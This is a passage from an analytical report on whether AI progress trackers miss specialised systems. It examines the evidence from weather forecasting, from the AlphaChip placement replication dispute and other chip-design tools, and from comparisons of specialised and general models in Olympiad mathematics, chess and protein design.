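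The reply is convincing for heat, though it covers only one year and does not cover cold or wind. Wessel and colleagues accept that learned models may still be limited in extrapolating beyond their training data. Physics World (2026) reports that Zhang and his co-author Sebastian Engelke are now testing ensembles and expect similar weaknesses. The Albany cyclone results give that expectation some support, since WeatherNext is an ensemble system and still underestimated the strongest storms.

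### What the trackers lose by leaving weather out

Weather forecasting has some of the best public measurement of any AI field. Google Research's *WeatherBench 2* publishes scorecards that closely follow weather agencies' routine checks, and Brightband's *Operational WeatherBench* ranks learned and physics-based models on live forecasts every day. Epoch AI's database lists GraphCast, but the ECI and METR's time horizon do not show that learned models overtook, within about four years, the physics-based models that specialists had been improving for decades.

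That ignorance matters very little for estimating when transformative AI will arrive. Weather models cannot directly speed up AI research, and their economic value is small compared with the effect of transformative AI. Google DeepMind estimates that tropical cyclones caused $1.4 trillion in losses over 50 years, an average of $28 billion a year. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, so preventing all of those losses would add less than 0.03%. Recent losses are higher than the average, and better forecasts also help farms and power grids, but people who are warned of a storm still cannot move their houses out of its path. Even a gain a hundred times larger, less than 3%, would be far smaller than the growth from an industrial revolution.

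Weather forecasting also has a weak link of the kind Charles Jones describes. A learned model can cut the forecast run from an hour to a minute, but the analysis it starts from is already at least six hours old. WeatherNext 3 gained more time by using fresher satellite data than it could have gained by running faster.

The publicly known systems also look unlikely to give any country a military advantage. Google has released the code and weights of WeatherNext 2 and its cyclone model, and ECMWF publishes the AIFS openly, so rivals can use the same forecasts. Methods have mostly come into weather forecasting from other fields. GenCast's diffusion method came from image generation, and WeatherNext 3 uses transformer layers.

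GraphCast could outperform physics-based weather models because ECMWF had already assembled 39 years of global weather data in one consistent format, with hundreds of millions of numbers in every snapshot. This suggests that a new archive of this kind could be an early sign of a similar jump in another field. People forecasting AI progress could watch for these archives in fields such as materials or drug chemistry, where better predictions have larger economic effects than better weather forecasts.

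## Chip-design tools: replications, disputes and company reports

Outsiders can rarely check a claim about chip design, whereas anyone can check a weather forecast a few days later. Companies keep their designs secret, and they manufacture only the layout they chose, so nobody learns how well a rejected layout would have worked. Checking chip-design claims matters more than checking weather models because better chips could speed up AI itself.

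### From idea to tape-out

A chip project starts with architecture, when engineers decide what the chip must do and how much memory and arithmetic it needs. They then describe its behaviour in a hardware language such as Verilog. From this stage until the end of the project, they verify the design by simulating the code and checking it mathematically, because they cannot repair most errors in a finished chip.

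Software next turns the logic code into a netlist, which is a list of components and the connections between them. Placement gives each component a position on the silicon, and routing draws the wires. Engineers check power use and timing and repeat these steps until every signal arrives soon enough. They then send the finished design to the manufacturer, a step called tape-out. A high-performance chip usually takes two to three years from concept to tape-out, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*.

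AI tools now exist for most of these stages. Language models write logic code and tests, and other programs search for better layouts. Researchers have argued most about the placement of macros, which are large blocks, mostly memory. The position of the macros limits where everything else can go, including the standard cells, the tiny components that do the logic. One design in the dispute has 324 macros and more than 2.5 million standard cells.

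### How AlphaChip places blocks

Google's AlphaChip treats macro placement as a kind of game, according to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trying actions and receiving rewards. The program divides the chip into a grid, groups the standard cells into clusters and places the macros on the grid one at a time. A simpler method then positions the clusters, and the program receives one reward for the whole layout.

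The reward is the negative of a proxy cost, a quick substitute for the qualities that engineers want. With the weights that Google engineers recommended to outside testers, the formula is:

proxy cost = wirelength + ½ × density + ½ × congestion

Density measures how crowded the components are, and congestion measures how crowded the wires are. To estimate the length of a connection, the program draws the smallest rectangle around the points to be joined and adds its width to its height. Points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 4) need a rectangle 3 wide and 4 high, so the estimate is 7. This is fast enough to score many layouts, but the formula doesn't measure timing.

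AlphaChip can also be pre-trained on older chips before it lays out a new one. For a 2021 paper in *Nature*, a Google team led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie pre-trained it for 48 hours on 20 blocks of the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's own AI chip. The team reported that AlphaChip then took less than six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human engineers on power, performance and area. The team also reported that it beat RePlAce, a placement program from the University of California, San Diego (UCSD), and simulated annealing, an optimisation method from the 1980s. Annealing makes random changes to a layout and keeps every improvement, but sometimes also keeps a change that makes the layout worse, to avoid getting stuck.

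Google put AlphaChip's layouts into production. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) lists 10, 15 and 25 of them in three successive TPU generations, the last of which is Trillium. Google used seven more in its Axion processor, and the chip company MediaTek extended the method for its own products.

### The replication and the reply

Google did not release the TPU blocks from the *Nature* paper, so outsiders had to test the method on other designs. It published code in January 2022, but supplied two components only as compiled programs, without source code. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at UCSD (2023) rebuilt the missing parts and reported that human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software all beat Google's method in their replication. The team later expanded this work into *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which has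 passed peer review at a journal.

In *The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023), the chip-design specialist Igor Markov drew on the first UCSD results and an unpublished paper by a second team at Google to argue that the *Nature* paper's claims rested on weak comparisons. The *Nature* team had given annealing fewer kinds of move than it could have used, and had run RePlAce on clusters of cells although its designers meant it for individual cells. The six-hour figure left out 48 hours of pre-training. Markov also thought that placing macros one by one on a coarse grid was a handicap, because other methods can move a macro again after placing it. *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (Markov, 2024), the version in *Communications of the ACM*, also alleged cherry-picking and misreporting.

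Goldie and colleagues deny any misconduct and say that Markov gives no evidence for it. They also say the UCSD team did not run their method, because it skipped pre-training and the program therefore had to learn placement from scratch on every chip. On Ariane, a public processor design, their program needed 48 hours without pre-training to approach the result it produced in six hours with it. They also objected to the amount of computing, the length of training and the old manufacturing technologies used in the UCSD tests. Of the four training runs for which the UCSD team had posted curves, two had diverged and two were still improving when they stopped.

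The UCSD team left out pre-training because Google had stated in its instructions that it could not share the pre-trained model, and that training from scratch gave results comparable to or better than the published ones. Google released a pre-trained model in August 2024, and Cheng and colleagues then reran their tests. The table compares the three set-ups. Collectors are the processes that play out trial placements for the program to learn from, and a smaller nanometre (nm) figure means a newer manufacturing technology.

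| | *Nature* paper, 2021 | UCSD, first study | UCSD, updated study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 TPU blocks | None | Google's released model |
| Collectors | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| Graphics processors | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Training rounds | – | 200 | Up to 400 |
| Technology | 7 nm or newer | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |

The updated study still used half as many graphics processors and collectors as Google had. Cheng and colleagues reply that extra collectors only speed up training, according to Google's later research, and that they matched the amount of data the program learns from at each step. Their AlphaChip run on Google's 7 nm version of Ariane reached a proxy cost of 0.761, better than the 0.787 in Google's public code repository, so they were probably running the program correctly.

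### What the second round of tests found

Cheng and colleagues tested three designs in each of three technologies, for nine cases in total. Annealing had the lowest proxy cost of any method in six of them. It also produced shorter wiring than pre-trained AlphaChip in seven of the nine, while using far less computing. According to the study's text, AlphaChip had better total timing in six cases, but the results table shows five. Human experts beat AlphaChip on the main chip measurements in five of the six cases with large designs.

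The table shows one of the nine, a four-core processor called BlackParrot at 45 nm. "Total lateness" adds up how late signals arrive across the chip, in nanoseconds, so lower is better. CPU-hours count each graphics processor as ten ordinary processors.

| Method | Wiring (metres) | Total lateness (ns) | Running time | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 33.2 | 1,487 | 64 hours | 21,507 |
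| Simulated annealing | 28.9 | 3,013 | 11 hours | 896 |
| RePlAce | 26.9 | 868 | 19 minutes | 0.3 |
| Cadence's commercial tool | 23.1 | 356 | 20 minutes | 2.6 |
| Human experts | 25.9 | 322 | Under 12 hours | – |

AlphaChip beats annealing on timing in this comparison but loses to every other method. At the cloud prices Cheng and colleagues quote, its run would cost about $2,100, compared with about $36 for annealing.

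Pre-training helped, but less than Google's team had reported. On Ariane, the program took about as long to reach a good layout with pre-training as without it. On a version of Ariane four times the size, with 532 macros, training from scratch failed and the pre-trained model succeeded. The pre-trained model took 189 hours to reach a proxy cost of 0.707, whereas annealing reached 0.693 in ten hours. Google's team says it uses AlphaChip on production blocks with more than 500 macros, so this was a fair size to test.

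AlphaChip could also succeed in one run and fail to learn in another with the same design, settings and machine. An engineer who gets a bad result therefore has to repeat the whole run to find out whether the program or the design is at fault.

Cheng and colleagues think the proxy cost is part of the problem. In 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane, it had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the final wiring length but only 0.05 to 0.09 with the two timing measures. Goldie and colleagues had already objected to an earlier version of this test because it included only layouts with a low proxy cost. Their objection has some merit, since a correlation usually looks weaker when the sample contains only good examples. But engineers choose among good layouts, so a measure that cannot rank those is of limited use.

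The new tests favour Google on another point. Its published method used approximate positions from commercial software to cluster cells, which the *Nature* paper did not mention. The first UCSD study had found that these positions shortened the wiring by up to 10%, which suggested that AlphaChip owed some of its success to the commercial software. In the updated study, AlphaChip did as well without these positions. Goldie and colleagues had reported the same from a test on a TPU block.

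### Nature, the court and conflicts of interest

*Nature* added a note to the paper in September 2023, warning readers that others had questioned its performance claims. The journal removed the note a year later, when it published an addendum by the authors. Goldie and colleagues quote a *Nature* editor as telling them in April 2024 that little in the paper needed correcting. Markov replied that the addendum addressed none of the major concerns, since its new results covered a single TPU block that outsiders cannot inspect. Kahng has retracted his commentary, which *Nature* ran alongside the paper.

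The legal case concerns Satrajit Chatterjee, a Google engineer who worked on the second team's critical paper. Google refused to publish the paper, and its internal committee concluded that the experiments did not support the paper's claims. Google fired Chatterjee in 2022, and he sued. In his *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023), he alleges wrongful termination and violation of a California whistleblower protection law. According to The Star's *Fired Google AI engineer’s whistleblower lawsuit moves ahead* (2023), a judge tentatively refused to dismiss these claims in July 2023. The ruling meant only that Chatterjee had described a valid legal claim, and a court could decide the case without deciding whether AlphaChip works. Goldie and colleagues cite a sworn statement by a Google investigator, who says Chatterjee told her that he suspected fraud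 but had no evidence of it.

Most of the people in this dispute have something at stake. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean are defending their own paper. Kahng's group developed RePlAce, one of the programs that Goldie and colleagues claimed AlphaChip beat, and he has said publicly that he reviewed the *Nature* paper before publication. He also supervised Markov's doctorate. Markov went to work for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and Goldie and colleagues say that he co-wrote the second team's paper and did not disclose this in his article. These interests don't show who is right, but they make the data more important than anyone's summary of it. The UCSD team has published its designs, scripts and results, and one reviewer independently reproduced the annealing runs.

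### What the public evidence settles

The version of AlphaChip that Google released does not beat good existing methods on public designs, and uses far more computing. The updated study addresses most of Google's objections to the first, and its results support the same conclusion. Patrick Madden of Binghamton University reached a similar result on 18 older chips using UCSD's runs. In Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar*, he calculates that Google's method needed 35% more wiring than RePlAce, while annealing needed 17% more.

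Nobody outside Google can verify whether AlphaChip beat Google's own engineers on TPU blocks. Goldie and colleagues describe a blind comparison from May 2020, in which engineers ranked anonymous layouts of 20 TPU blocks. AlphaChip beat one commercial program on 13 blocks and lost on 4, and it beat another on 15 and lost on 1. If the methods were equally good, a result as lopsided as 15 to 1 would occur less than once in a thousand trials, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But Google has not released the blocks, and its software licences forbid it to publish the details. The settings of the commercial programs, or some feature of TPU blocks that suits AlphaChip, could explain part of the gap.

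AlphaChip's production record is weaker evidence than it looks, because it cannot show that a commercial program would have done worse. Markov suggests that Google may have used AlphaChip on unimportant blocks to support its own research. Goldie and colleagues find this absurd, because a TPU is a multi-billion-dollar project and its engineers took a long time to trust the tool. Their reply seems right to me, since engineers would hardly accept bad layouts in such a chip. The layouts were therefore probably good.

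The updated study is also limited because it left out DREAMPlace, a newer program for positioning standard cells that Google now recommends using with AlphaChip. The UCSD team excluded it to test the method as published in 2021. Google's current internal version may be better than the version tested. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction of the *Nature* claims by anyone outside Google. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) still treats expert quality as a goal for the field, and proposes learning what makes a good layout from human experts' work instead of using a fixed formula.

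### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve in 2025. A user supplies a program and an automatic test that scores it. Google's Gemini language models propose changes to the code, and the system tests each new version and stores the ones that score well. It then shows some of these to the models as a starting point for the next round. Because the test rejects code that doesn't work, the models can make many bad suggestions without doing harm.

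Google reports that AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications in a Gemini training kernel, a small and heavily used piece of code. This made the kernel 23% faster and cut total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, doubling efficiency is worth about four months of progress, so a 1% saving is worth less than two days.

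The other gain came from AlphaEvolve rewriting the Verilog code for a TPU's arithmetic circuit to remove unnecessary bits. TPU engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly, and Google included the change in an upcoming chip. Google's researchers acknowledge that standard software in a later design step found the same saving independently. A language model can therefore make a correct improvement to expert-written logic code, but the finished chip might have been the same without AlphaEvolve's change.

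Google reported both gains itself, and outsiders cannot rerun either test. The claims are still more believable than a general claim of faster design because they are small and specific, and because Google's engineers would have noticed if the training code had not sped up.

### Jalapeño

On 24 June, OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, which is designed for inference, or running trained models (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI says the project went from design to production in nine months and that its own models sped up the work. According to All About Circuits, the nine months run from initial design to tape-out, and OpenAI calls this the fastest development of a custom chip ever.

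The length of the project depends on when counting starts. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) report that design work began in mid-2024 and that the project took about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out. This is compatible with OpenAI's account if OpenAI started counting about seven months after the first engineers joined. Sixteen months seems the fairer figure to compare with the usual two to three years from concept to tape-out, since both should include the early work on the concept.

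OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has given the most specific account of what AI contributed. Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* reports that the company had its models use a great deal of computing power to improve components that people had already optimised. The models made parts of the chip much smaller and found changes that would have taken human designers weeks. All About Circuits reports that Brockman also told CNBC he was surprised by how much the models had shortened the schedule.

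Weeks of saved work cannot explain most of a reduction of a year or more. If a normal project takes 30 months, AI alone would have had to remove almost half the work to cut it to 16 months, and 70% to cut it to nine. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* instead attributes the short schedule to Broadcom's decade of experience in packaging chips and its years of work on custom processors for other customers. Jalapeño also does a narrower job than a general graphics processor, so there was probably less to design.

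The Jalapeño chip is real and seems to be good. Shan and colleagues tested it in OpenAI's laboratory, at the company's invitation, and called it industry-leading. But the chip's quality is not evidence about how its designers made it, because there is no version designed by the same team without AI to compare it with.

### Agents from the software vendors

Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens sell most of the software that engineers use to design chips. In 2026 all three have promoted AI agents that write logic code, build tests and look for errors, with vendor claims of up to 40 or 50 times faster validation. These figures are best cases, which may come from one task on one customer's design, and customers whose trials failed are unlikely to appear in the announcements.

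Independent evidence is scarce partly because standard licences from commercial vendors forbid public comparisons, as Goldie and colleagues note. Cadence and Synopsys have loosened their rules since 2022, which allowed the UCSD team to publish its scripts. UCSD's results for Cadence's macro placer, which did very well, are probably the best outside measurements of a vendor's product. That tool has existed since 2019, however, and no outside group appears to have run a comparable test on the new agents.

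The agents run on general-purpose language models and use the vendors' established software as tools, so they are not specialised systems in the way AlphaFold is. A better language model should make a better agent. AlphaEvolve works in a similar way, and so did OpenAI's models on Jalapeño. General trackers therefore cover the main component of these systems but do not score the systems themselves.

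Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, a company based on the thesis that AI can make chip design so fast that AI models and the chips they run on will improve each other in a quick cycle.

### How much of the schedule the gains touch

No outside group has confirmed that an AI tool shortened a whole chip project. The best-documented candidate for a time saving is macro placement, which Google says takes people weeks or months and takes AlphaChip hours. If macro placement takes people six weeks, it accounts for about 5% of a 30-month project. The table applies the speed-up formula to this estimate, to lower and higher estimates, and to two versions of the vendors' claim. A common rule of thumb is that verification takes about half the effort on a complex chip, so the last row is close to the largest speed-up the vendors' claim could imply.

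| What the tool speeds up | Share of the project | Overall speed-up | Months saved of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro placement, if it takes two weeks | 1.7% | 1.02x | 0.5 |
| Macro placement, if it takes six weeks | 5% | 1.05x | 1.5 |
| Macro placement, if it takes three months | 10% | 1.11x | 3 |
| One-fifth of verification, 40 times as fast | 10% | 1.11x | 2.9 |
| All verification, 40 times as fast | 50% | 1.95x | 14.6 |

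The best estimate for the documented gains is therefore about 1.05x, which is generous. It assumes that placement work delays everything else, although engineers do many tasks in parallel. It also credits AI with the whole saving, although Cadence's older tool places macros in minutes. Compared with that tool, AlphaChip's verified gain is roughly zero.

The vendors' claims could matter much more, but that depends on how much of the verification work the agents speed up, and hardly at all on whether the speedup is 40-fold or 50-fold. A useful test would compare two similar teams, one with the agents and one without, on total verification hours and the number of errors missed.

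Manufacturing time further reduces any overall speedup. Shan and colleagues' timeline puts Jalapeño's tape-out around the end of 2025, and Futurum Group expects large-scale deployment to start at the end of 2026. Adding a year for this step turns a 30-month design project into a 42-month wait for working chips. The estimated speedup from macro placement then falls from 1.05x to 1.04x, and the most optimistic reading of the vendors' claims from 1.95x to about 1.5x.

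## Whether general models catch up with specialised ones: mathematics, games and biology

The new chip-design agents run on general-purpose models and call older specialised software as a tool. If general models usually acquire the abilities of specialised systems, a tracker that leaves out a specialised system misses its ability only for a while, and the length of that delay is what matters to a forecaster. Mathematics, games and biology have each had a famous specialised success with a known date, so it is possible to check when, or whether, general models could do the same.

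### How AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof find proofs

Google DeepMind built two programs for competition mathematics and tested them on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students. Contestants get two 4.5-hour sessions to solve six problems, each worth seven points.

AlphaGeometry combines a language model with a symbolic engine, a program that uses the rules of geometry to derive new facts from known ones. When the engine gets stuck, the language model suggests an extra point or line, and the engine tries again. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes a problem where AlphaGeometry 2 had to prove that two angles add up to 180°. It added a point that formed a right angle with two corners of the triangle, which created several pairs of similar triangles needed for the proof.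 AlphaGeometry 2 could solve 83% of the IMO geometry problems from the previous 25 years, compared with 53% for the first version.

AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. Each step is a command called a tactic. Suppose the goal is to prove that some prime number is larger than n. One tactic might introduce p, the smallest factor of n! + 1 above 1. The program must then show that p is prime and that p is larger than n. The second is true because n! is divisible by every whole number from 2 to n, so dividing n! + 1 by any of them leaves a remainder of 1.

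*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof chooses tactics. A neural network with 3 billion parameters reads the remaining goals, proposes tactics and estimates how many steps the longest branch of the proof still needs. A search program uses these outputs to decide what to try next. Each goal needs only one successful tactic, but if that tactic splits the goal into parts, the program has to prove all of them. Lean rejects invalid steps, so the finished proof is sound, although it may prove the wrong statement if someone mistranslated the problem.

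AlphaProof's network first trained on general text about code and mathematics, then on about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean, and finally on its own attempts at proofs. To supply enough problems for this last stage, the team had a version of Gemini translate about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements. Even a bad translation was useful for training, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the resulting statement.

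This main phase took the equivalent of one Google AI chip running for about 80,000 days. Google rates the chip at roughly 9 × 10^14 operations a second, so the total was at most about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. That may be several times the compute used by the largest biology models in Epoch AI's database, but it is below 10^25 FLOP, which dozens of published models have reached or passed.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generates variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains on them before returning to the original. On past IMO problems outside geometry, it solved 33% with two chip-minutes per problem and 58% with an average of 500 chip-days of this extra training, or 360,000 times as much chip time.

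### Three Olympiads

In July 2024 AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems. They scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 human contestants won. AlphaProof solved three of the problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. But experts had to translate the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof needed two to three days to solve each one.

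General models did better a year later. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each scored 35 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026). Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, so nobody had to translate the problems into a formal language. Hubert and colleagues' paper, published that November, still describes the IMO as out of reach for current language models.

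In 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu reported perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a result only seven of 666 human contestants achieved. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) adds that the investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four more systems and reported the full 42 points for each. Those four results are weaker evidence because, according to Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026), the IMO organisers graded only the two Chinese entries, while agents running on Anthropic's Claude graded the others.

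The specialised systems therefore led by at most 12 months, since the IMO takes place once a year and general models could have passed 28 points at any time between contests. The two kinds of system also differed less than this lead suggests, because the 2024 programs already relied on general models. AlphaGeometry 2's language model was based on Gemini, and Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied hundreds of guesses at the answers, most of which AlphaProof quickly disproved.

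Specialised provers have also improved since 2024. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a system that searches for proofs in Lean. It reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, as general models did that year. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two provers solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for university students. Another prover, Gauss, wrote about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify Fields Medal-winning proofs about sphere packing. General models can now find many proofs by themselves, but mathematicians who want certainty still need a checker such as Lean.

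Trackers do cover the mathematical ability of general models. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the ECI. A forecaster following only general trackers would have missed AlphaProof in 2024, but would have seen a similar ability in general models within about a year.

### Chess engines are still far ahead

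Games give the opposite result. DeepMind's AlphaGo reached the level of top professionals at Go in 2016. Its successor AlphaZero, which DeepMind described fully in 2018, learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, and became better than any human at all three. Given a position, AlphaZero's network suggests moves and estimates who will win. A search program uses this output to look further ahead and choose a better move. The network then trains to predict the search's choices and the final result of the game, which makes the next search stronger.

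Language models play chess much worse. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had models from early 2026 play 40 games against each opponent without a list of legal moves. A model that proposed four illegal moves in a row lost the game. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, needed fewer than 0.2 retries a game on average, while the weakest ones often needed more than ten. Most errors came after the opening, probably because models had memorised standard openings.

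The Elo scale rates players by their results against each other. A player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(rating gap / 400))

The table collects ratings from several sources. Each source calibrated its scale differently, so small gaps mean nothing.

| Player | Elo rating | Kind of system |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 3652 | Chess engine |
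| Leela Chess Zero | 3444 | Chess engine |
| DeepMind's chess transformer | 2895 | Language-model design, trained only on chess |
| Queen, with Leela's network inside | 2697 | Language model joined to an engine |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1869 | General model |
| OpenAI o3 | 1686 | General model |
| Average chess.com user | 611 | Human |
| Queen, without Leela's network | 514 | Language model |

The first three ratings come from *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), Gemini's from Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*, o3's from Chessdom, and the human average from *LLM CHESS* (2025). If the scales matched exactly, Gemini 3.1 Pro would score about one point in 29,000 games against Stockfish. Language models do worse on other tests. In *ChessArena* (2026), none of 13 models could beat Maia-1100, a program that plays at the level of a human amateur.

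These ratings, apart from Queen's, are from April 2026 or earlier, so the newest models may play better. However, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* puts OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 model that predicts the next move without reasoning about it, at around 1700. General models seem to have improved little at chess since then, although over the same period they went from failing Olympiad problems to perfect scores.

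The design of language models does not explain the gap. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports that a model with the design of Meta's Llama reached an estimated rating of 2630 after training on chess, stronger than about 90% of human grandmasters. Developers could probably make a general model play well by training it heavily on chess, but they have little reason to, since Stockfish is free and a model can call it.

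Queen, which Princeton researchers released in October 2026, combines a small language model with the network from the chess engine Leela. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) explains that the network reads the board and the language model turns the network's output into a move and an explanation. Without the network, the language model lost all 32 of its games, so Queen's strength at chess comes from the specialised network.

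Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also found that skill at one game does not carry over to another. Gemini 3 Pro led at chess but lost money at poker, where GPT-5.2 won the most. The language models played poker only against each other, so the results don't measure any lag behind Libratus, the program that beat top professionals at two-player poker in 2017.

### Which ideas carried over

A narrow system can also affect general AI through its methods. Some of AlphaProof's methods clearly come from AlphaZero. Hubert and colleagues say so, and several of them, including David Silver, also worked on AlphaZero. A proof has no opponent and no standard starting position, so they could not use self-play and used the 80 million translated problems instead.

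The link to general models is weaker. AlphaZero and today's reasoning models both use large-scale reinforcement learning with rewards that a computer can check, such as a win at chess or a correct answer in mathematics. Hubert and colleagues cite OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as proof that this method works for language models. If o1, released in September 2024, did draw on AlphaGo, the idea took eight years to reach general models. But reinforcement learning is decades older than AlphaGo, so the similarity does not prove that AlphaGo led to o1. AlphaProof cannot have been the source for o1, which came out about seven weeks after DeepMind announced AlphaProof's Olympiad result.

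AlphaZero's search has had less success in language models. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had tried this kind of tree search while developing R1 and could not make it work at scale. R1 instead reasons by writing one long chain of text, and can go back to correct mistakes along the way. The evidence therefore supports the view that language models and AlphaZero share a training principle, but not that the whole AlphaZero method transfers.

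### Agents that use protein tools

I know of no blind test in which a language model working alone predicted protein structures as well as AlphaFold. Zheng's folding benchmark, in which coding agents relied heavily on databases, suggests that language models alone do not match it. General models have instead become useful in biology by running specialised programs.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that two Claude models had designed binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target, with little human involvement. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* gives success rates above 20% across 15 targets, from 0% on the worst to as high as 90% on the best. Anthropic puts the usual rate in the field at 10 to 15%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Two outside firms made and tested the designs, so the laboratory results are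 more credible than a company's own tests, but the comparison with the usual rate is still Anthropic's. Scientists had already studied most of the targets extensively, so success on unfamiliar ones may be lower.

Adaptyv Bio, one of the two firms, says that a general model plans the campaign while specialist models predict structures and design proteins. Human protein designers also use such programs. The higher success rate therefore suggests that Claude used the tools well, but it does not show that Claude can do without them.

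Companies now sell this arrangement as a product. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) describes an app that connects Claude to the tools and software packages researchers already use. A day after the app launched, Basecamp Research (2026) made its specialised models for designing antibiotics available through it. Better specialised models would make such agents more capable even if the language model stayed the same, but a tracker that tests the language model without its tools would not show the gain.

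### The disputed enzyme

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a "novel enzyme system". According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a large DNA database for interesting new reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Over 21 hours, 950 agents picked out 3,500 of them, which Anthropic then narrowed to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. The pattern resembles the bacterial system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Anthropic says this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

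Anthropic does not yet know what the viral sequences do, and no peer-reviewed journal has published the work. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results interesting but preliminary and said they do not demonstrate gene editing. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, called the work "genuinely intriguing" in Anthropic's news release.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished research describes essentially the same finding. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. If information from those conversations reached the model, the result would be weak evidence that Claude can make discoveries. Otherwise, the agents independently found in a day what Mestre says he had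 already found, which would be impressive, although he may have learned much more about the system than they did. Only Anthropic has the training data and records that could show whether the information reached the model.

The claim is a possible case of general agents leading rather than catching up, because no specialised program seems to have found the system first.

### Measuring the lag

The table dates each ability from the first specialised system to show it. "Absorbed" means a general model can do the task without calling a specialised one.

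| Task | Specialised system | General model | Lag | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics, silver level | July 2024 (AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2) | July 2025 | 12 months at most | Absorbed |
| Olympiad mathematics, gold level | 2025 (Aristotle) | July 2025 | None | Absorbed |
| Chess, better than any human | 1997 (IBM's Deep Blue) | Not yet | 29 years so far | Separate |
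| Go, top professional level | 2016 (AlphaGo) | No known case | 10 years so far | Separate |
| Predicting protein structures | 2020 (AlphaFold 2) | No known case | 6 years so far | Separate, though agents call the tools |

An average of these lags would be meaningless because three of them have not ended. Their lengths also depend heavily on the starting date. Counting chess from AlphaZero in 2018 instead of Deep Blue would cut the lag from 29 years to eight.

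The five rows cover only three fields, and general models have caught up in one. Even if the three were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the share of fields in which general models have caught up would run from about 1% to 91%. The sample isn't random, because I chose the cases for their famous specialised successes, which leaves out tasks that general models did first. Google DeepMind also built most of the specialised systems, so the cases partly reflect one company's choice of problems.

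Specialised systems can lose their lead within a year, as in mathematics, or keep it for decades while general models improve rapidly at almost everything else, as in chess. Even these few cases show that a forecaster cannot assume that every ability missing from the trackers will soon appear in them, or that none will.

The cases also suggest that general models may catch up quickly when the task already consists of text and the skill is useful elsewhere, as with mathematical proof. They may never need to catch up when they can call a tool that does the job with little compute, such as AlphaFold or Stockfish. I formed this explanation after seeing the cases, so it needs testing on others, such as weather forecasting. If it is right, general models will keep calling systems like GraphCast instead of learning to forecast the weather themselves.

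## Studies of what specialised systems did to research output

If general models keep calling AlphaFold instead of replacing it, its value depends on how much it speeds up the research around it. A blind test cannot measure that, so economists have compared scientists, laboratories and proteins before and after the tool arrived. AlphaFold 2 suits such studies because it has a clear starting date and few biologists had expected predictions that good. Google DeepMind released the code and the first 365,000 predicted structures in July 2021.

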